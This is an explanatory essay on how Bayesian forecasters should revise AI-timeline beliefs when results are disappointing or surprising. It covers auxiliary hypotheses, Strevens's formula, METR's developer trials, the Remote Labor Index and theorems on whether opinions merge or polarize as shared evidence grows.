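A forecaster who accepts a number can still choose which belief to revise. If companies earn little from AI, someone with short timelines can lengthen them or decide that firms are slower to use new tools than she had thought. If AI does very well on a hard test, someone with long timelines can shorten them or decide that the test measures less than it seemed to. In both cases, the second option keeps the timelines unchanged by revising an *auxiliary hypothesis*, one of the background assumptions the forecaster needs to get from the main hypothesis to a prediction.

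A forecaster can nearly always reconcile an unfavorable AI result with her timeline by changing some auxiliary hypothesis. If she is a Bayesian, though, the result will usually still lower the probability she gives that timeline, by an amount that depends largely on how strongly she believed the auxiliary beforehand.

### The Duhem-Quine problem

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early 20th century, argued that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself. To predict what an experiment will show, they also need assumptions about their instruments, the surroundings and much else. If the prediction fails, at least one of these beliefs is wrong, but the experiment doesn't reveal which. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains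 that someone can keep any belief by changing enough others, if necessary by deciding that she is hallucinating. Quine thought that observation alone doesn't rule out such changes, though he didn't consider them sensible.

One of Duhem's examples was Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. Newton and his followers thought light was a stream of particles, and calculated that it should travel faster in water than in air. Foucault found the opposite. Duhem argued that this refuted only Newton's system as a whole, which included assumptions about how water acts on the particles. Physicists who cared enough could have built a different particle theory to fit the result.

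Changing an auxiliary is sometimes the right thing to do. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. That led them to Neptune in 1846. Le Verrier, who had done some of the calculations, then explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit without it. According to *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018), Le Verrier died convinced that Vulcan was real.

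### What a failed prediction costs

In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens worked out how a Bayesian should divide the blame. Let h be the main hypothesis and a the auxiliary, and suppose that together they rule out a result that then occurs. If all we learn is that h and a aren't both true, the new probability of h is:

$$P(h \mid \text{not both}) = \frac{P(h)\,\bigl(1 - P(a \mid h)\bigr)}{1 - P(h)\,P(a \mid h)}$$

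Before the failure, h could be true with or without a. The failure rules out the case in which both are true, so the numerator is the probability that h is true and a is false. The denominator is the total probability of the remaining cases, including those in which h is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives short timelines a probability of 80%, and her auxiliary is that firms quickly profit from useful AI. The profits don't appear. The table shows what happens to both beliefs, if she treated them as independent beforehand:

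| Auxiliary before | Auxiliary after | Short timelines before | Short timelines after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23% | 80% | 62% |
| 95% | 79% | 80% | 17% |

If she was only mildly confident that profits come quickly, she mainly revises that belief and keeps her timelines. If she was nearly certain of it, she has to revise her timelines instead, even though she was equally confident in them at the start in both cases.

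The formula is simpler in odds form, where the failed prediction multiplies the prior odds of h by 1 − P(a|h), the probability that the auxiliary is false if the hypothesis is true. In the first row, odds of 4 become 4 × 0.4, or 1.6. The multiplier is the likelihood ratio, and it can't exceed 1, so blaming the auxiliary limits how far the odds of h fall but can't make the failed prediction count in favor of h.

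### What the formula leaves out

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplification was much stronger than it appears and that it oversimplified the problem. Strevens replied that they had misread his aims. Gershman leaves the philosophical dispute aside because he wants to explain how people resist changing their minds, not settle how they should.

The simplification matters a lot for AI results. It requires the failed result to be as probable if h is true and a is false as it is if h is false. The next table relaxes this requirement. In every row, the hypothesis starts at 80% and the auxiliary at 60%, and the result is impossible if both are true.

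| Chance of the result if h is true and a is false | Chance of the result if h is false | h afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 62% |
| 50% | 100% | 44% |
| 100% | 25% | 86% |

The first row is Strevens's case. In the second row, giving up the auxiliary makes the result possible but not likely, so the excuse protects the main hypothesis less. Many excuses for AI results are like this. Slow adoption, for example, is compatible with flat profits but also with modest growth.

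In the last row, h becomes more probable after the failed prediction because the result was even less likely under the rival hypothesis. The forecaster who expected adoption to lag could gain confidence in short timelines from the study of coding activity in the same way, because she had a positive reason to expect a large rise in code with few extra releases. Someone who says only that adoption might be slow has explained why the result doesn't refute short timelines, but hasn't shown that it supports them.

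To explain why people's beliefs may be so robust, Gershman assumes that people consider only a few auxiliaries, each of which predicts either the result or its absence almost with certainty. After a surprise, only the auxiliaries that fit it perfectly survive, so the belief is protected as strongly as in Strevens's formula. There is some evidence that people think this way. Four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, not that it was unreliable. A forecaster who reasoned like these children would overestimate how well her favoured auxiliary explains a disappointing result.

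### Excuses made before and after the result

Philosophers call an auxiliary hypothesis *ad hoc* if someone adds it purely to accommodate awkward evidence. Bayes' rule has no separate penalty for this. In Gershman's account, an ad hoc hypothesis is one that has a low prior probability and makes the evidence very likely. The hypotheses that Neptune and Vulcan existed were both ad hoc.

The order of events still matters in practice, because the calculation uses the probability that the forecaster gave the auxiliary *before* the result, and few people remember that probability accurately once they know what happened. If someone says after a weak profit report that she had always expected adoption to be slow, we can't tell whether she belongs in the 62% row or the 17% row unless she wrote down her forecast beforehand.

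Several psychologists, including Gary Marcus in 2013, have argued that Bayesian accounts of thinking can fit any behaviour if the researcher picks convenient priors. Gershman replies that if we measure a person's prior and likelihoods separately, Bayes' rule allows exactly one posterior, which we can compare with what the person actually believes. He adds that nobody has yet systematically tested his own account of auxiliary hypotheses this way.

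The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a different test, which applies to a series of revisions over time. He described a *research programme* as a hard core of central claims surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, scientists keep the core and adjust the belt. Lakatos thought this was often reasonable. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearest stars would appear to shift as the earth moves round the sun, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published.

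Lakatos called a programme *progressive* if its revised versions predict new facts that would be unexpected under rival programmes, and at least some of these predictions come true. He called it *degenerating* if the revisions predict nothing new, or only things that turn out false. His example of degeneration was Marxism, whose defenders explained each failed prediction with auxiliary hypotheses "all cooked up after the event" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*). He also allowed that a degenerating programme can recover, so the result of his test is never final.

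Applying the test to forecasters requires predictions on which the two camps differ. AI benchmarks have been less useful for this than one might expect. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Those who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone with long timelines can still expect fast benchmark progress. Epoch AI points to Ege Erdil, who expects AI to take decades to reach that level, and Eli Lifland, who expects it much sooner. They differ crucially in how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress toward it.

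### The main auxiliaries of each camp

Five auxiliary hypotheses matter most in arguments about AI timelines. In the table, *elicitation* means getting an AI system to show everything it can do, through good instructions, suitable tools and practice.

| Camp | Auxiliary | Results it absorbs | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | Adoption is slow | Weak economic effects of strong AI | Effects appear after a delay, first in firms that reorganized early |
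| Short timelines | Elicitation was poor | Disappointing trials and tests | The same model does much better with better tools or more practised users |
| Long timelines | The test was contaminated | High benchmark scores | Scores fall on new problems of equal difficulty |
| Long timelines | AI succeeds only at checkable tasks | Proofs and coding results | Messy work improves far more slowly |
| Long timelines | The bottleneck lies further ahead | Any success so far | Progress stalls at some later obstacle |

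A test is *contaminated* if the AI's training data included the problems or their answers. Contamination and poor elicitation are the easiest of the five to check, because researchers don't have to wait for the economy to change. They can check for contamination by writing new problems, and for poor elicitation by giving an old model better tools.

The claim about checkable tasks takes longer to test because messy work is hard to measure. Wiblin (2026) describes the attempts so far as odd experiments, including simulated vending machines, a real café and a real shop. The AI managers of the café and shop have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

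The hypothesis that AI will hit a later bottleneck is the most flexible. Until a forecaster names the bottleneck, the hypothesis fits every AI success short of transforming the economy. It therefore protects long timelines from those successes, but they can't support it either. A forecaster who instead predicts that AI will stall on projects lasting longer than a month could be proved wrong.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

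*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) tested whether AI tools made skilled programmers faster. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

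Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five had contributed. They also wrote that future models might speed up developers in the same setting, and that existing models might do so with better prompting or tools. The second possibility is the elicitation auxiliary. They published it alongside the slowdown result, so it wasn't a prediction of that result, but it did come before the next one.

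In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. AI appeared to cut task time by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. The estimated cut for the new developers was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, and both intervals include zero.

Some developers refused to take part in METR's trial because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR (2026) concluded that, because of this selection, its figures probably understate the benefit of AI and the data are only very weak evidence of how large it is. METR proposed this auxiliary hypothesis after seeing the data, but supported it with surveys and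 interviews. If the hypothesis is right, a trial with better compliance should find a larger speed-up, which METR can check.

We can't tell from the second trial whether elicitation was the problem in the first. The developers had newer models as well as more experience with AI, and both camps expected models to improve. To isolate the effect of elicitation, METR would have to give experienced users the models from early 2025.

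The original slowdown was probably only weak evidence against short timelines, because almost nobody had expected it. The economists whom Becker and colleagues asked predicted a 39% time saving, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in short timelines and thought they implied a 90% chance that AI would speed the developers up. Strevens's formula would lower her confidence to 29%, but it assumes that people with long timelines had fully expected the slowdown. If the slowdown had a 15% chance under long timelines and a 10% chance under short ones, the likelihood ratio is 2/3 and her confidence falls only to 73%. These chances are invented, but the forecasts are a good reason to think that the ratio was fairly close to 1.

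The trial is stronger evidence against a belief that both camps often rely on, that workers can tell how much AI helps them. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the first trial. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because they concern different people and value isn't the same as speed. Still, METR's staff, who knew the trial best, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR weakly favours the view that knowing about the trial made their estimates more accurate, though it may also have made them too cautious.

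### The Remote Labor Index

The next case mainly challenges long timelines. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported a top score of 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other recent models. Readers who distrust developers will somewhat discount the score Anthropic published for its own model.

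The 2.5% score was awkward for people with short timelines. They could say that the agents were still immature, an excuse that implied a steep rise within a few years. The rise came in 13 months. This supports the view that AI is improving quickly, but it doesn't confirm that elicitation was poor in 2025, because the higher score came from a new model.

For people with long timelines, the natural auxiliary hypothesis was that AI does well only where a computer can check the answer. Marcus had stated a moderate version in advance, predicting that mathematics would gain more than other fields. That version survives, because AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and still falls short of a professional on most freelance projects. The stronger claim, that little of the progress carries over to work that people have to judge, now looks much less plausible. A defender could reply that a freelance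 project is still fairly well defined, with a written brief and one product to deliver. That may be right, but defenders should have said so when AI's score on freelance projects was 2.5%.

Suppose a forecaster began with 80% on long timelines and had three reasons for them. He thinks a score of about 40% by November 2026 had a 50% chance if timelines are short. The table shows how probable it was under each of his reasons, and how his confidence in them changes if timelines are in fact long:

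| Why timelines are long | Before | Chance of the score | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds only at checkable tasks | 60% | 5% | 0.03 | 15% |
| A bottleneck lies further ahead | 30% | 50% | 0.15 | 75% |
| Some other reason | 10% | 20% | 0.02 | 10% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.20 | 100% |

The score had a 20% chance if timelines are long and a 50% chance if they are short, so the likelihood ratio for long timelines is 0.4 and his confidence in them falls from 80% to 62%. The checkable-tasks explanation becomes much less likely, and the later bottleneck becomes his main reason for expecting long timelines.

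This is legitimate, though it can look like moving the goalposts, because he had given the bottleneck 30% beforehand and he lowered his probability by 18 percentage points. If he had given 90% to checkable tasks and 5% to each of the other reasons, it would have fallen to 39%. Someone who switches from the first reason to the second and stays at 80% has made an error, whichever reason turns out to be true.

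### Company profits

Forecasters with short timelines have to explain the results of company surveys. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. If AI is close to transforming the economy, one might expect that share to be rising.

Slow adoption is the obvious auxiliary hypothesis, and it long predates the survey. The economist Paul David argued in 1990 that factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to be redesigned. For AI, the study of software developers had pointed to human bottlenecks three months before McKinsey published. None of this shows that any given forecaster believed the hypothesis before the survey.

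Suppose two forecasters both give short timelines an 80% chance. Both think a flat share had a 60% chance if timelines are long, a 50% chance if they are short and adoption is slow, and a 10% chance if they are short and adoption is fast. Before the survey, one gave slow adoption an 80% chance and the other gave it 20%. The first therefore gave a flat share a 42% chance if timelines are short, so her probability of short timelines should fall to 74%. The second gave it only an 18% chance, so his should fall to 55%. Both can offer the same explanation afterwards, but his probability should fall about four times as far as hers.

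AI companies' sales complicate the excuse that adoption is slow. The forecasters in Epoch AI's survey mostly had fairly short timelines, yet they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. It was $30.4 billion. People who blame slow adoption now have to make the narrower claim that firms buy the tools quickly but take years to reorganize around them. The revenue is also some evidence against the view that AI impresses people without being useful to them, though firms do sometimes pay for things that don't help.

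METR's survey suggests another explanation, which fits long timelines better. At the median, workers said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. One reason may be that people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. A researcher can now build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon, and may do so even if the project hardly needs one. If many of the gains are like this, profits will stay flat even after firms finish reorganizing, whereas if adoption is merely slow, profits should rise first at firms that changed their working methods early.

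McKinsey's 37% figure can't distinguish these explanations. It is the share of companies that report *any* effect, so it would stay the same even if the effect doubled at every one of them. A survey that followed the same firms for several years and recorded the size of the effect would be a much better test. Forecasters who rely on slow adoption could make their claim easier to refute by saying now how many years of flat profits they would accept before abandoning it.

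### One excuse for several results

How much confidence a forecaster loses in a hypothesis after several failed predictions also depends on whether one auxiliary can explain them all. In Strevens's formula, let the hypothesis start at 80% and each auxiliary have a 60% chance of being true if the hypothesis is. If giving up a single auxiliary explains three failures, the forecaster ends at 62%. If each failure needs a separate auxiliary to be false, and the auxiliaries are independent, the odds fall from 4 to 4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.26, and she ends at 20%. Gershman describes conspiracy theories as an extreme case, in which each doubtful claim needs another doubtful claim to support it.

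Slow adoption by firms explains flat profits, but it can't explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, because those developers already had the tools. Someone with short timelines therefore needs a further explanation for the slowdown, such as poor elicitation. The two explanations aren't fully independent, since people who are still learning to use AI get less out of it, and so do their employers. The combination is therefore somewhat more probable than it would be if the two were unrelated.

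A forecaster with long timelines has the opposite problem. He can explain the Riemann proof, the freelance projects and almost anything else that AI achieves by saying that some unnamed bottleneck remains, so he never needs a second excuse. But people with short timelines expected those successes too, so the evidence will favor his view over theirs only when progress stalls. A brief pause between models won't be enough unless he has said beforehand where the stall should come and how long it should last.

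## Whether enough shared evidence brings opinions together

It may take years to tell whether AI progress has stalled, so we need to know what happens to a disagreement as shared evidence accumulates. Several theorems guarantee that, under certain conditions, people's probabilities come together as their shared evidence grows without limit, even if they started far apart. Statisticians call this *merging of opinions*. AI forecasting may well fail the most important condition, which is that people can use the evidence to distinguish the competing hypotheses.

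### What the theorems guarantee

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the simplest result in 1954. As Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) describe it in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, a Bayesian who gives the truth some probability will eventually learn it, as long as the signals are informative. Two such people must therefore end up agreeing. For example, suppose encouraging AI results make up 70% of all results if timelines are short and 30% if they are long, the results are independent, and everyone knows these figures. An encouraging result then multiplies the odds of short timelines by 7/3, and a discouraging one multiplies them by 3/7. If 70 of the first 100 results are encouraging, the odds grow by a factor of about 500 trillion, which outweighs any ordinary prior.

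Joseph Doob proved a related theorem in 1949 for quantities that can take many values, such as the bias of a coin. If endless data would reveal the true value, a Bayesian is certain in advance that her beliefs will settle on it, but only according to her own prior. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) mentions the extreme case of a prior that puts all its probability on one value. The theorem still applies, but a person with this prior will never learn the true value if it is a different one.

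In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who see the same observations, which don't have to be independent. The main condition is that the two agree on which events have zero probability, however much they disagree about the rest. Both are then certain that, after some finite number of shared observations, their probabilities for every future event will be close and stay close. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the theorem as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

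Robert Aumann's better-known theorem of 1976 applies to people who start with the *same* prior. If their posteriors are common knowledge between them, those posteriors must be equal, as Pacuit and Yang (2025) explain in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*.

### How long merging takes

None of these theorems limits how much evidence people will need before they agree. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates two people who watch the same coin. One starts by expecting 11% heads and the other 89%. The distance between them is the largest difference in their probabilities for any event in the coin's entire future, ranging from 0 for full agreement to 1. Averaged over 80 simulated runs, this distance was still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000.

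This measure is strict because it includes events that depend on the exact bias of the coin. For the next toss alone, the two people's probabilities of heads are less than 1.5 percentage points apart after 500 tosses. How quickly opinions merge therefore depends a great deal on the question. But AI forecasters don't have 500 independent results on anything, since most results come from a few laboratories whose models resemble one another.

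Opinions can also move apart before they merge. In another of QuantEcon's examples with two people, one of them expects the distance between their opinions to grow from 0.20 to 0.23 after a first observation and to vanish after a second.

### Agreeing about the data but not about their cause

Blackwell and Dubins proved that people will agree about future observations, but forecasters usually care about an underlying fact that the observations are only evidence for. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, give the example of the dispute over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Agreeing on how often news reports would mention the weapons would not have settled whether they existed.

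A variation on Savage's example shows how people can reach one of the two kinds of agreement without the other. Ruth gives short timelines a probability of 2/3 and Sam gives them 1/3. Both are 90% sure that encouraging results make up 70% of the total if timelines are short and 30% if they are long. They give a 10% chance that these percentages are reversed, perhaps because companies announce more breakthroughs when progress stalls.

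In an endless series of results, 70% are encouraging. Ruth and Sam now agree completely about future results, but the 70% has two possible explanations. Either timelines are short and results point the usual way, or timelines are long and results point the wrong way. The 70% had a 90% chance of appearing if timelines are short and a 10% chance if they are long, so the whole series amounts to a single likelihood ratio of 9 for short timelines. Ruth ends at 95% for short timelines and Sam at 82%, and more results of the same kind won't move either of them.

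When two or more states of the world would produce the same data, no amount of that data can show which one is true. Economists call this *partial identification*. It doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which covers only questions that the observations eventually settle.

### Tiny doubts that leave a large gap

In that example, smaller doubts would mean a smaller lasting disagreement. If Ruth and Sam each gave the reversal 1% instead of 10%, they would end at 99.5% and 98%. But Acemoglu and colleagues prove that being almost certain how to read the evidence does not guarantee near-agreement. For any model in which people are certain what signals mean, there is a way to add a vanishingly small amount of doubt so that both people expect a substantial disagreement to last for ever.

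Their main example has two possible states of the world and two kinds of signal. Here is a version with Ruth and Sam, who keep their priors of 2/3 and 1/3:

1. Ruth is 99% sure that about 70% of results point towards the truth, give or take half a percentage point. She therefore expects 70% encouraging results if timelines are short and 30% if they are long.
2. Sam is 99% sure of the same thing with 72% in place of 70%, so he expects either 72% or 28% encouraging results.
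3. Each keeps the remaining 1% for the possibility that the share could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely, whether timelines are short or long.
4. They watch an endless series of results and learn the exact share that are encouraging.

Suppose the share is 70%. Ruth expected exactly this if timelines are short, and allowed for it under long timelines only through her 1% doubt. Her likelihood ratio is about 9,900, so she becomes nearly certain that timelines are short. Sam expected 72% or 28%, and 70% is outside both of his narrow ranges. He allowed for it only through his 1% doubt, which makes it equally likely under short and long timelines. His likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and his opinion doesn't change.

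| Share of encouraging results | Ruth, from 67% | Sam, from 33% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 72% | 67% | Nearly 100% | 33 |
| About 70% | Nearly 100% | 33% | 67 |
| About 30% | Nearly 0% | 33% | 33 |
| About 28% | 67% | Nearly 0% | 67 |
| Anything else | 67% | 33% | 33 |

They remain at least about a third apart whatever happens. Reducing the doubt from one in a hundred to one in a million doesn't close the gap, and neither does bringing 70% and 72% closer together, as long as the ranges also shrink and don't overlap. Before seeing any results, Ruth is 99% sure that she will learn the truth and 99% sure that Sam won't, while Sam is equally sure of the reverse. Each expects to end up, on average, about 56 points from the other.

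Ruth and Sam would agree if neither had any doubts about their background models. If the share were 72%, Ruth would put the extra two points down to chance, because 72% is much closer to 70% than to 30%. She would do so even after a billion results, when chance could no longer explain the difference. Savage's theorem therefore relies on people never questioning their background models, however badly the models fit. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this unreasonable. Inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country may conclude that it has a secret weapons programme, but if they find residue in every building, they should start to suspect their instruments.

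### Whether near misses count

Ruth's doubts are rather strange. With a share of 72%, she has missed by 2 points if timelines are short and by 42 points if they are long, but she treats these misses as equally surprising. Most people would think a small miss more likely than a large one. How much more likely depends on the *tails* of their distributions, meaning how fast the probability of a miss falls as the miss gets larger.

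Acemoglu and colleagues work out when the tails allow agreement. Let f be the density of misses, and let m measure how sure Ruth is of her model, so that a higher m makes every miss less likely. When the share is the 72% that Sam expected, Ruth's likelihood ratio for long timelines against short ones is:

$$\frac{f(0.42\,m)}{f(0.02\,m)}$$

If this ratio shrinks to zero as m grows, people with tiny doubts end up disagreeing only slightly. That happens with thin tails, as in the normal and exponential distributions, where a large miss becomes ever less likely relative to a small one. With fat tails, as in the Pareto and t-distributions, the ratio approaches a positive number, so Ruth always keeps some belief in long timelines even after Sam has none.

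Fat tails can arise from ordinary assumptions. If someone believes that errors follow a normal distribution but doesn't know how spread out it is, their overall distribution for the errors is a t-distribution, which has fat tails. People who argue about what benchmarks measure are probably in a similar position.

But the lasting disagreement can be very small. Suppose Ruth and Sam both start at 50%, and the chance of a miss falls with the square of its size, which is one kind of fat tail. They end only about 0.2 percentage points apart if they expected to see 70% and 72%, but 20 points apart if they expected 60% and 80%. With tails like these, a large permanent gap requires a large difference in what people expected to see. The main example has a gap of a third because the doubts in it don't depend on the size of a miss.

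### Coming together before moving apart

People who will end up permanently disagreeing may first nearly agree for a long time. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any length of time, if the doubts are small enough, two people's beliefs will probably become very close and stay close for at least that long before they separate. A few results carry only coarse information, which people with slightly different models interpret in the same way. The differences between the models matter only once the data are detailed enough to reveal them.

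In the example with 70% and 72%, suppose 22 of the first 30 results are encouraging. Ruth and Sam would then both be more than 99% sure of short timelines. If the true share of encouraging results is 72%, Ruth would need about ten thousand results to notice that her model is slightly wrong and move back towards her prior.

This limits what the theorem can explain about AI, because forecasters have only dozens of relevant results, perhaps hundreds. With so few, tiny doubts about what the results mean can't explain why forecasters disagree today. Either their doubts must be large, or the evidence must have been unable from the start to distinguish the hypotheses. The theorem still gives a reason not to treat a few years of convergence as proof that a dispute is over.

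### Consensus or polarization

Blackwell and Dubins's result requires people to agree on what is possible, but Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* (2021), see no reason why rational people must do so. If one person gives an event a probability of zero and another gives it one in a million, their probabilities are nearly equal, but the second person can no longer be certain that their opinions will merge. When there are too many possibilities, people cannot avoid giving some of them a probability of zero. For example, the exact long-run share of encouraging results could be any number between 0 and 1, and a person can give positive probability to only some of these numbers.

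Nielsen and Stewart therefore ask what happens if two people agree only partly on what is possible. They assume that both see the same evidence, that it eventually settles every question, and that neither rules out any finite set of results that the other thinks possible. Under these assumptions, each person must expect either that their opinions will merge or that the distance between them will approach its maximum of 1. They can't expect the distance to settle somewhere in between or to swing back and forth forever.

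Suppose Vera gives a 10% chance to the long-run share being exactly one half and spreads the other 90% smoothly over all values. Will spreads all of his probability in the same smooth way, so he gives "exactly one half" a probability of zero. Vera must then give a 90% chance to their opinions merging and a 10% chance to complete polarization. Will is certain that their opinions will merge, because Vera hasn't ruled out anything he thinks possible.

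If the share really is one half, Vera becomes sure of it, while Will still gives that exact value zero probability. But Will's estimate also approaches one half, so the two make almost identical predictions about the next result. Their polarization is complete only on whether the share is exactly one half, which no finite amount of data could settle.

The law also doesn't cover partial identification, because it assumes that the evidence eventually settles every question. If two explanations still fit the evidence, two people's opinions can end up any distance apart.

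### Repeating the coding result

In the earlier example based on the study of software developers, one result (much more code but few extra releases) polarized Forecasters A and B. A began with 70% on short timelines and 80% on slow adoption, or lag, and B began with 20% on each. Now suppose that independent studies keep finding the same result. The middle columns use the original table of probabilities, and the last two use the same table with one small change, explained below.

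| Studies with this result | A, original | B, original | A, changed | B, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| 1 | 77% | 10% | 74% | 9% |
| 2 | 85% | 8% | 79% | 6% |
| 4 | 93% | 11% | 86% | 6% |
| 8 | 97% | 21% | 90% | 6% |
| 16 | 99% | 54% | 90% | 6% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 94% | 90% | 6% |

In the original version, A and B polarize over the first two studies. From the third study on, both become more confident of short timelines, but A rises faster at first, so the gap keeps growing, to a peak of about 82 points after four studies. The gap then closes, and B passes 50% after sixteen studies.

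B eventually favours short timelines because the result is slightly less likely under the explanation he first preferred than under another. The result has a probability of 0.5 under long timelines with prompt adoption and 0.6 under short timelines with lag. B started with 64% on the first combination and 4% on the second, a ratio of 16 to 1. Each study divides that ratio by 1.2, so sixteen studies are enough to reverse it. His probability for short timelines falls at first because the early studies are also strong evidence against short timelines with prompt adoption, which made up most of his original 20%.

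Assuming that every study finds the same pattern favours A, though. If timelines are short and adoption lags, only 60% of studies should find it, and each study that doesn't slightly favours B's explanation. With that mix of results, B would typically need about 140 studies to reach 50%. Nobody is going to run 140 independent studies of this kind, so A and B could both update rationally and still be far apart for the rest of their careers.

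The changed version replaces the 0.6 with 0.5. Short timelines with lag and long timelines with prompt adoption now make the result equally likely. The studies eliminate the other two combinations but don't change each forecaster's original ratio between these two. A had 56% on the first and 6% on the second, so she ends at 0.90 on short timelines. B had 4% and 64%, so he ends at 0.06. Both give the next study a 50% chance of finding the pattern, so comparing their predictions of such studies can't show which of them is right.

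This is partial identification. Danenberg's lasting polarization over two linked questions arises in the same way, because the evidence there can't separate two combinations. Nobody knows the real probabilities to the nearest tenth, so A and B can't tell whether they are in the version where they eventually agree or the one where they never do.

### Forgetting that two beliefs are linked

B's recovery in the original version also depends on his remembering, as the studies accumulate, that if timelines are short, adoption almost certainly lags. In *Dimensionality and Disagreement*, Loh and Phelan (2018) study people who instead store one probability for each question and treat the questions as unrelated when new evidence arrives.

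If A and B simplify their beliefs in this way, then after four studies A gives short timelines a 96% probability and B gives them 0.5%. B's probability never recovers, because he considers separately the two parts of the explanation that would have changed his mind. For people like this, more evidence increases disagreement, even where careful Bayesians would come to agree. Real forecasters who publish only a headline date and argue about adoption separately may be doing something similar.

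### Evidence that could separate the explanations

To break the tie in the changed version, A and B need evidence that is more probable under one of the two surviving explanations than under the other. A bigger study of the same kind won't help. Another impressive score on a coding test won't either, because both explanations allow for AI that produces a lot of code.

Forecasters A and B could examine the code that developers write but don't release. If adoption lags, much of it should be good work waiting for review. If AI is better at producing code than at producing software people want, most of it shouldn't be worth releasing. Suppose independent reviewers judge most of it worth releasing, and this result had an 80% chance under the first explanation and a 20% chance under the second. A's probability for the first explanation would rise from 90% to 97%, and B's from 6% to 20%. A second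 independent review with the same outcome would raise B's to 50%, which no number of repetitions of the original study could do.

Researchers could also test AI agents outside firms by giving them whole software projects, from the first idea to a product that strangers choose to use. If human bottlenecks hold back releases, agents that work without them should do well. Or researchers could measure the lag itself by following the same firms for several years after they adopt AI. This would be unusually informative after many coding studies, because only two explanations would be left. Proof that adoption lags would then leave only short timelines with lag, and would bring both forecasters' probability of short timelines close to 100%. After a single study, the same proof would have left them at 80% and 29%.

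Each of these tests needs its own background model. A and B might disagree about what counts as code worth releasing, which would give them a third variable to argue about.

### Short timelines come due first

The disagreement can also end when the forecast's deadline passes. "Transformative AI by the end of 2030" will then be either true or false. If A and B agree on what would count, they will both be at 0% or both at 100%, even if they still disagree about what any benchmark or coding study meant.

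This test works differently for the two camps. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, A's claim has failed, but someone who expects it in the 2050s still has two decades before the predicted date. An early arrival would immediately refute the long timeline, which can gain support only as years pass without transformative AI.

Forecasters whose predicted date has passed can name a new one, but the years without transformative AI still count against the view of the world that led to the first date. Suppose transformative AI has a 25% chance of arriving each year in a fast world and a 2% chance in a slow world. Forecaster A gives the fast world a 70% probability, and forecaster B gives it 20%. A year without transformative AI has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.98, or about 0.77, for the fast world relative to the slow one. After four such years, A's probability for the fast world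 is 44% and B's is 8%. After ten, they are 14% and 2%.

Waiting therefore brings A's and B's opinions together even if the coding studies never do, but it can't help anyone who has to decide before 2030 how to prepare.

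## Ambiguous evidence and polarization that can be foreseen

The coding study that polarized Forecasters A and B could have brought them closer instead, so neither could have known beforehand which way it would move them. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) complains that this is true of all standard Bayesian models. An outsider who already knows the result can predict that two people will polarize over it, but they can't predict it themselves, because the martingale property rules out expecting their own beliefs to move, on average, in a particular direction.

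Yet people often foresee how their opinions will change. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted a certain distinction about meaning, and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion on it. But he could tell that his choice of university would probably give him one, even though the choice was not evidence about meaning.

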